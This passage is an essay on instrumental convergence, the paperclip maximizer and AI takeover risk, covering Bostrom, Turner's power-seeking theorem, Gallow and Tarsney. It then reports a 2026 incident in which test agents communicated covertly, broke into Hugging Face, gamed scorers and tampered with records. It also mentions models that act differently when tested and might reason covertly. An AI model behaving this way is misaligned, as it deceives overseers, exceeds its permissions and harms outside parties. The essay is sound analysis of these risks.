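A machine built to make a million paperclips leaves people alone at first because a failed attempt to seize power would prevent it from reaching its target. Bostrom argued in 2014 that the danger may start later, when the machine has made the million and can only reduce its remaining uncertainty about whether it has succeeded.

Suppose the machine has made its million paperclips and used every safe method of checking, but still sees a one in a billion chance of a mistake. If it controlled the Earth, it could remove almost all of that doubt. With a 10 per cent chance of success, trying to seize control raises its probability of having met the goal by about one in ten billion. If the goal is to have made a million paperclips at some time, a failed attempt can't undo what the machine has already done, so it has nothing to lose and makes the attempt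 even for this tiny gain.

A small change to the goal reverses this. Suppose the million paperclips must still exist at the end of the century, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the owners will melt them down after a failed attempt. The attempt then lowers the machine's chance of meeting its goal by 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009, which is nine million times what it could gain.

Bostrom is right that a cap doesn't make a goal safe by itself, but a capped goal is much easier to outweigh than an unlimited one. Valuing human survival as much as 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips did not restrain the machine with the unlimited goal. Once the machine with the capped goal has met its target, it would gain so little from conquest that even a faint preference for saving electricity would stop it from trying. An engineer who capped the goal and added a modest penalty for disruption would therefore change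 the machine's behaviour a great deal, provided that the machine really acquired the cap and the penalty.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together when they talk about instrumental convergence:

- Having power or resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them.
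- These agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The example shows that these claims are very different. Any of the three machines could use free steel and electricity, if only to guard against a factory fire. But at the start, only the machine with the unlimited goal and no concern for people would take the Earth by force.

The paperclip story illustrates the claim about usefulness for only one goal, so it cannot show that the claim holds for a wide range of goals. Bostrom also stipulates that the machine's goal is unlimited and that nothing else matters to it.

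The argument for catastrophe needs the claim that a superintelligence would pursue certain goals to a catastrophic degree, but Thorstad finds that many later writers define instrumental convergence only as the claim that such goals are useful. Leonard Dung, for example, defines it as the claim that certain goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Someone who accepts this definition has agreed to very little about what a superintelligence will do.

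### Whether extreme resources would even help

Thorstad's objection does not challenge the claim about usefulness. Sharadin's criticism in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* is more radical. He asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither of the two kinds of answer philosophers have proposed supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

The more familiar answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This requires something to compare the action with, and that can't always be doing nothing. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes his goal, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that we should always compare an action with a particular alternative.

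How worrying a reason is depends on the alternative. A man with almost any goal has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison, since the poison would kill him, but his neighbours needn't worry unless he is likely to face that choice. An agent with almost any goal likewise has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none at all, but it will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin suggests that we could make sure there is another option by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. He thinks the dangerous claim, that almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, is plainly false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming a billionaire.

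The other answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which the agent has counted 99 per cent of them fits the goal better than one in which the agent has counted half. Merely owning more things doesn't improve the fit unless owning them is part of the goal.

Trying to get a million dollars before buying the gum would only delay the purchase, as with Gallow's quart of milk. This holds even if, as a defender of Bostrom might reply, the money would help a little because the buyer could pay the shopkeeper to open early.

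Sharadin's argument works well for goals like these, and it explains why the machine in the example runs its factory when its goal is only a million paperclips. It works less well for unlimited goals. He replies that even if extreme resources would help with such a goal, trying to get them is harder than trying to get moderate ones and may fail more devastatingly, so it need not make the goal more likely to be achieved. But nobody can finish making as many paperclips as possible, so plans should be compared by the expected number of paperclips rather than the probability of achieving the goal. By that measure, an attempt that fails nine times out of ten can still be far better than running the factory. A basic income would not be enough for this machine either. Sharadin makes a stronger point when he notes that Bostrom has not shown that most superintelligent agents would have open-ended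 goals.

### Turner's theorem about most rewards

Other researchers have tried to prove results about many goals at once. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to the agent by a fraction γ. Turner and colleagues rearrange the rewards among the states and ask which actions are best under most arrangements.

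In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two corners and move freely between them. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the off state and the two corners. A patient agent will end up wherever the reward is 3. In four of the six arrangements that is a corner, so most arrangements favour entering the room over switching off.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

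Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect by acting optimally from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power should concern only the future. E is the average over the rewards that the states might have, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. In the small case, the off state has a power of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. Each corner has a power of 2⅔, because an agent there can choose the better of two corners.

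Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most arrangements of rewards, whatever the discount rate γ. They also prove that an act that leaves more futures open is best at least as often as one that leaves fewer, provided the agent can't reach those futures another way. One act leaves more futures open than another if its futures include a relabelled copy of the other's. Since an agent that has been switched off has only one future, agents will tend to avoid being switched off. From this, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

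One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem doesn't show that agents would try to disempower humanity, though it might explain why an agent that was already trying to do so would resist being switched off. Power here means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that position in order to save the whales.

If the theorem's reasoning held, the danger would also be easy to remove. Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states where the agent can do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two corners, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 98 of every 100 arrangements, so most agents would go there and stay. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see how similar the Dreamland states are and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but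 it also undermines the original count, because the case for avoiding shutdown depended on the off state being only one state.

His remaining objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap these numbers, we describe a person who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her, most rearrangements give a crime the highest reward, but he is no more likely to commit one.

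The Dreamland objection seems to me the most damaging. To count options, we have to decide which differences between states matter. That depends on what the agent cares about, which the theorem was supposed to let us ignore. The objection about the old lady is strong only if the agent has learned decent values. Thorstad knows that he did, but engineers may not know this about a new system.

### Gallow's random desires

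Gallow also assumes that we know nothing about a superintelligence's desires, but he allows it to care about anything, including how it gets what it wants. He imagines an agent called Sia. Our best guess about how well a possible world would satisfy her desires is the same for every world. We think she is as likely to like a world more than we guessed as to like it less by the same amount, and learning how she feels about one world tells us nothing about how she feels about another.

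Gallow proves that if Sia faces a single decision, then for any two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, however useful one of them might sound. When she has three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance, if we also assume that the strengths of her desires follow the same bell curve for every world. In his example with three acts, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

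He finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of decisions. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for five days, and taking one ends the game. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all the others, and if she is equally likely to prefer any of the five, the chance of that is one in five. So she tends to keep her options open. Now suppose she can either choose between two prizes with her present desires or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. Changing her desires leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two. If, as far as we know, she is equally likely to prefer any of these three outcomes, the chance that she keeps her desires is two in three.

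Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, technology, self-improvement or resources. He gives a case in which keeping options open means risking death. Sia, his hypothetical agent, can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so if she picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, she will probably play.

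This artificial game shows that a preference for more options is different from a preference for survival, but not that random agents usually risk their lives. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. He concludes that judging the danger requires evidence about the desires real systems will have.

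### Tarsney's agents and absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. His random agents maximize expected utility. He assumes that every rearrangement of an agent's utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that we cannot rule out any pattern of utilities in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. In his sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

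If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that another does, and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position's range of lotteries extends the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Extra money or energy might widen an agent's range in this way by making the agent more effective at whatever it tries to do. Looser definitions of power, which let us relabel the outcomes before comparing the ranges, support weaker predictions.

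Tarsney also gives some support to survival as a convergent goal. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and if it could have brought about the same one by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as many possibilities. The apparent conflict with Gallow comes from different assumptions. Gallow allows Sia to care whether she is alive and idle or dead, even if everything else is the same, so being idle doesn't reproduce the outcome of being dead. Tarsney's assumption suits a paperclip machine well, because the machine cares only about the number of paperclips, but it suits an agent with desires about its own existence or conduct less well.

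We can't always predict an agent's choices from power alone. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth will choose the first ability, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees one it likes, while the second ability would give it only a five in six chance. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, which gives that outcome a probability of a half instead of a third. Neither ability gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations, by power or anything else, could always predict which one a random agent is more likely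 to choose.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind could be in a better situation, and being very close to absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. It is relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it is risky and closes off other things they want, such as a quiet life.

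An agent can want power in this sense without wanting others to have less of it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so polite that they would go along with whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is presumably true of people and a paperclip machine. But the theorems are about what an agent gains for itself, and Tarsney leaves open whether it would also disempower everyone else.

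His results fit the three machines quite well. He notes that an agent will accept some risk to reach a position that widens its range in every direction, as long as the risk is small enough, and how small depends on the goal. The machine with the unlimited goal will accept near-certain failure. The machine that wants a million paperclips, before it has met its target, will accept only a chance of failure below 1 in 10,000.

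### Which goals lead to the same result

Calculating digits of pi or counting grains of sand can lead to the same result as making paperclips when the agent values further units enough to take serious risks for them, can turn matter and energy that people need into more units, has time to do so, and has no other concern strong enough to stop it from causing the harm. Fetching a quart of milk as soon as possible lacks at least two of these features, because the agent doesn't value extra milk enough to take serious risks for it and doesn't have time to turn other resources into more. If the goal is a million paperclips, the agent doesn't value further units enough to take serious risks until it has made the million, and afterwards it does only if it cares about nothing else.

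Bostrom's claim about almost any other goal is therefore too strong. It is true of many goals if it means only that more resources would be useful. But the paperclip machine's willingness to risk everything comes from the shape of its goal, and nobody has shown that most possible goals have that shape.

Garfinkel's point about airliner windows applies to all these theorems, since engineers don't choose goals at random. Real goals could be more or less dangerous than random ones. Companies often want more of something with no obvious limit, such as sales or viewing time, so real goals might be open-ended more often than random ones. But companies also reject products that harm their customers, and training may give a system several goals that limit each other.

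To support the default conclusion, someone would have to show that a superintelligence's goals will probably be open-ended in the dangerous way, and not just wrong. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. The evidence has to cover how much the system values human survival compared with the largest gain it could make without us. Examples from small systems are little evidence of this. One system learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering tomatoes, because it was rewarded for seeing fewer dry ones, and another chopped down trees so fast that it ran out of them. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer and less extreme as systems train on a wider range of situations. That is plausible, but a rare mistake could still matter if the system that made it were powerful enough.

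Building a superintelligence could still be dangerous even though the argument does not establish that it would seek power by default. Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, though he is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves. Whether a machine tries to seize power also depends on its chance of success, not only on its goal. The machine whose goal is capped at a million paperclips, if it has not yet made them all, stays in its factory when the seizure has a 10 per cent chance of success but makes the attempt when the chance is 99.999 per cent.

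## Whether such a system could prevail, and what recent AI behaviour shows

The argument for catastrophe depends heavily on Power, the premise that the machine can get its way against human resistance, because a machine that expects to lose has less reason to fight. The paperclip story assumes both Power and Capability, the premise that people can build a superintelligence. Reasons for either premise have to come from elsewhere in Bostrom's 2003 paper, or from what AI systems have done since.

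### Why Bostrom thought a superintelligence could win

To support Capability, Bostrom relied mostly on other writers, who expected superintelligence within a few decades because computers were getting faster and researchers were getting better at imitating the brain's methods. He allowed that superintelligence might take much longer. The human brain proves that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent, though not that people can build a more intelligent one.

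He also said that, besides planning better than people and inventing new weapons, a superintelligence might do research better than all humans combined. It could improve its own hardware and source code, and copy itself at almost no cost if it had the hardware to run the copies. A machine with enough computers could add the equivalent of a thousand good engineers in an afternoon, while a country would need twenty years to raise and teach them.

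These are reasons to think a superintelligence could become powerful, but it might not start out powerful. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn will usually lose to a beginner with a king and two queens. Whether the machine wins depends on its skill, but also on what it controls at the start and how soon people notice what it is doing.

### Rivals, slow progress and physical limits

The ease of copying also counts against Bostrom's suggestion that the first superintelligence might be unrivalled. If an AI system is software, a thief can copy it too. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI developers' security is too weak to prevent such theft. He doesn't find more rivals reassuring, because if a developer slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its work and overtake it.

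Rival machines protect people only if some of them take our side. In the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto in November 2026 and published with Wiblin, Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and people who want to stop them are as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition doesn't require one machine to defeat all the others, so a takeover could involve several rivals.

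Garfinkel's doubt about a sudden jump matters because the speed of progress determines how much of an advantage a lead gives. Suppose one developer is six months behind another. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader's system is 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.4, times as capable, which could be a trivial advantage. If capability doubles every month, it is 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, times as capable, which could be decisive.

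Christiano expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more AI research. His main comparison, reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), is with mathematics, where he argued that AI had produced more advances in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way, but acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. This difference matters because a mathematician can check a proof without training a large model. He accepts that the present pace can't last indefinitely but sees no evidence that it will slow in the next four years.

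Physical limits affect even a machine that thinks extremely fast. Suppose a fraction f of the time needed to develop a weapon goes on building and testing, which faster thinking can't shorten, and the machine does everything else s times as fast as people. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1/(f + (1 − f)/s).

If building and testing take half the time, the overall speedup stays below 2 even for a machine that thinks a million times as fast as we do. If they take a tenth of the time, it stays below 10. The machine might reduce this share, f, by running better simulations or many tests at once, so the formula doesn't set a fixed limit, but it shows why fast thinking alone isn't enough.

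Converting the planet would also take time. If a thousand-tonne factory built a copy of itself every year, and every copy did the same, the factories would take about 62 years to reach the mass of the Earth. This limits how quickly the machine could finish, but it would need only a tiny part of the Earth to defeat us.

The machine also would not have to do all the physical work itself. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. Human conspirators already use these methods and sometimes succeed, but most conspiracies fail, so the case for Power depends on the machine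 being much better at conspiring than people are.

### Estimates from late 2026

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI takeover is. In an interview published on 16 November 2026, Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In his lectures he called the risk of takeover within three years high, and said the odds would be roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking for himself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) still promotes the book of the same name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. Narayanan and Kapoor remain much more sceptical of an AI that nobody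 could control. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) describes their view of that year's incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

Christiano says his numbers are judgements. He has no quantitative model behind them and no set of similar past events to calculate a frequency from. His figures also don't imply that superintelligence would lead to takeover about 30 per cent of the time (10 per cent divided by one in three), because only the one in three assumes that developers don't slow down.

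His estimates also cover much more than the paperclip argument does, including takeovers by many systems with any mixture of goals. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but unlike the story's conclusion, his definition of takeover doesn't require that nobody survives.

### Asking language models about paperclips

Researchers have also put the paperclip story to language models. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a model recall 824 works, mostly science fiction, in which a robot or an AI makes an important decision, and turn those decisions into questions with good and bad answers. In the question based on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI says that it exists to maximize paperclips, that human bodies are a source of atoms and that it is already planning how to get control of mines and power grids. It then asks what to do.

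The model under test, a version of Google's Gemini, judged seven possible answers, such as treating people as a resource or halting and asking its creators for guidance. It agreed with three human raters about all seven when its prompt included a list of ethical rules. Sermanet and colleagues then tried to trick it with four more prompts, including one in which the AI's owner insists that the human species can't survive without unlimited paperclip production. They tried each prompt with and without the rules, and the model judged taking over the world's economy undesirable in all eight attempts.

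Sermanet and colleagues conclude that an AI that makes trivial mistakes about what people want may be powerful in some narrow field but is unlikely to be powerful in general. They call this the Paperclip Paradox. They think their data may count against the orthogonality thesis, although they accept that failing to trick the model doesn't prove the paperclip scenario impossible.

The results count against the popular version of the story, in which a brilliant machine takes its orders too literally because it lacks common sense. The machine in Bostrom's book could understand its makers' intentions and would presumably pass this test, so the results don't count against Orthogonality.

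Another result in the same paper gives Orthogonality a little support. On questions where the raters were unanimous, the model agreed with them on 79.4 per cent of the answers when its prompt contained no rules, but on only 23.3 per cent when the researchers told it to swap its ideas of good and bad. A model that had lost track of ethics would have been guessing, and would have scored about 50 per cent. To score 23.3 per cent, it must have still recognised most of the bad answers and labelled them as good, using the same moral knowledge for the opposite purpose. Adding a long list of rules to the prompt raised agreement to as much as 92.3 per cent, so the model was also easy to steer back. However, a prompt isn't a final goal, and the experiment is little evidence of what a system would do with a goal it had acquired in training.

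These answers are weak evidence of how a system would act, as is GPT-4o's refusal when Thorstad questioned it. The model only labelled answers that the researchers supplied, and it had nothing to gain from a bad one, whereas the machine in the story expects to gain a planet's worth of paperclips.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for instrumental goals more directly. It compared models trained by direct reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting results, with models trained on people's preferences between answers. The researchers expected the models trained for results to use more means that nobody had requested. One model given the task of making money pursued self-replication. This is relevant to Convergence, since more copies could earn more money, but tests designed to bring out such behaviour can't establish how often it would appear in ordinary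 use.

Even a well-designed test may make a system look safer than it is. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can become aware of being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A reassuring answer may therefore show only that the system recognised the question, and the paperclip story is so well known that almost any model would recognise it.

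### The break-in of July 2026

A system's behaviour when nobody has asked it about ethics is better evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

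The trouble usually began when agents were accidentally given an impossible task. They looked for ways to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents' main motive for attacking a company was to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part anyway. Many were trying to get around a check they thought the scorer would make, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never included that check.

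The event is good evidence for a limited version of Convergence. Nobody had asked the agents to communicate, break into a company or tamper with records of their actions, but all of these looked useful for getting a pass. Tampering with records also resembles what the premise calls preventing interference, because the agents were trying to avoid disqualification. Agents with many different tasks worked together on the same methods of cheating, which illustrates shared means better than a story about one machine can. Still, the tasks were similar and had the same kind of scorer, so they varied far less than goals involving paperclips, pi and grains of sand.

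It also supports part of Pursuit, since these agents kept looking for a way to pass after the permitted ways had failed. The worked example in the last section helps to explain how a limited goal could lead to this. If the machine whose goal was a million paperclips had found its factory broken beyond repair, staying there would have been worth nothing, and a 10 per cent chance of success by force would have been its best option. An agent given an impossible task is in the same position. Passing a test is a goal with an upper limit, but that limit doesn't protect outsiders when the agent can't reach it by permitted means and gives little weight to the harm.

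The agents weren't simple maximizers, though, at least not of their own scores. Some joined experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about passing its own test would have had little reason to do this unless it expected something in return.

For Power, the event shows that AI agents working together could get past one real company's defences, but it is weak evidence that they could overcome a determined human response. The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day. The agents never had to hold out against people who knew what was happening and were trying to stop them.

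These tests also don't show that AI agents usually behave like this. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in the tests never joined in. Those that did were already working on hacking tasks, so breaking into a computer system was a smaller step for them than for a system that manages a factory. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of individual runs, most of which they had to analyse with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

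Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The warning is easiest to justify as one about the means agents use, because these agents had ordinary aims and were given their tasks by people, but still did serious things that nobody had asked them to do.

### What a takeover attempt would have added

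According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the lectures, Christiano thinks the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. Christiano and Wiblin say it differed mainly in that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

Treating people as obstacles and attempting a full takeover are both close to premises of the paperclip argument. A machine that treats people as obstacles has gone from preventing interference by a scorer to preventing interference by human beings. Full takeover would make sense only for an agent whose goal gave it a use for lasting control. The July agents seem to have had nothing like the fixed, unlimited goal in the story, and an agent whose goal is to pass a test has no obvious use for the Earth once the test is over.

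Christiano doesn't find this gap very comforting. In Wiblin's summary, current training methods produce models that want high scores and that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. People decide how to score a system and can switch it off, so a system that cares enough about its scores has some reason to want control over those people. How strong that reason is depends heavily on how far ahead the system looks. A system that cares only about the score on its present task has little to gain from a takeover that would last for centuries. If training gives it a lasting desire for high scores, it has more to gain from permanent control, and its goal is more like the paperclip machine's. The July event doesn't settle which kind of system training is more likely to produce.

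Developers can penalise cheating, but Christiano says that models sometimes respond by learning to cheat more cleverly. Cleverer cheating would also make the next incident harder to interpret. The investigators worked out what the July agents were trying to do largely by reading the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Kapoor and Narayanan report a fear in the AI safety community that agents will learn to reason covertly. If they do, finding no sign of ambition in their written reasoning will be much weaker evidence that they have none.
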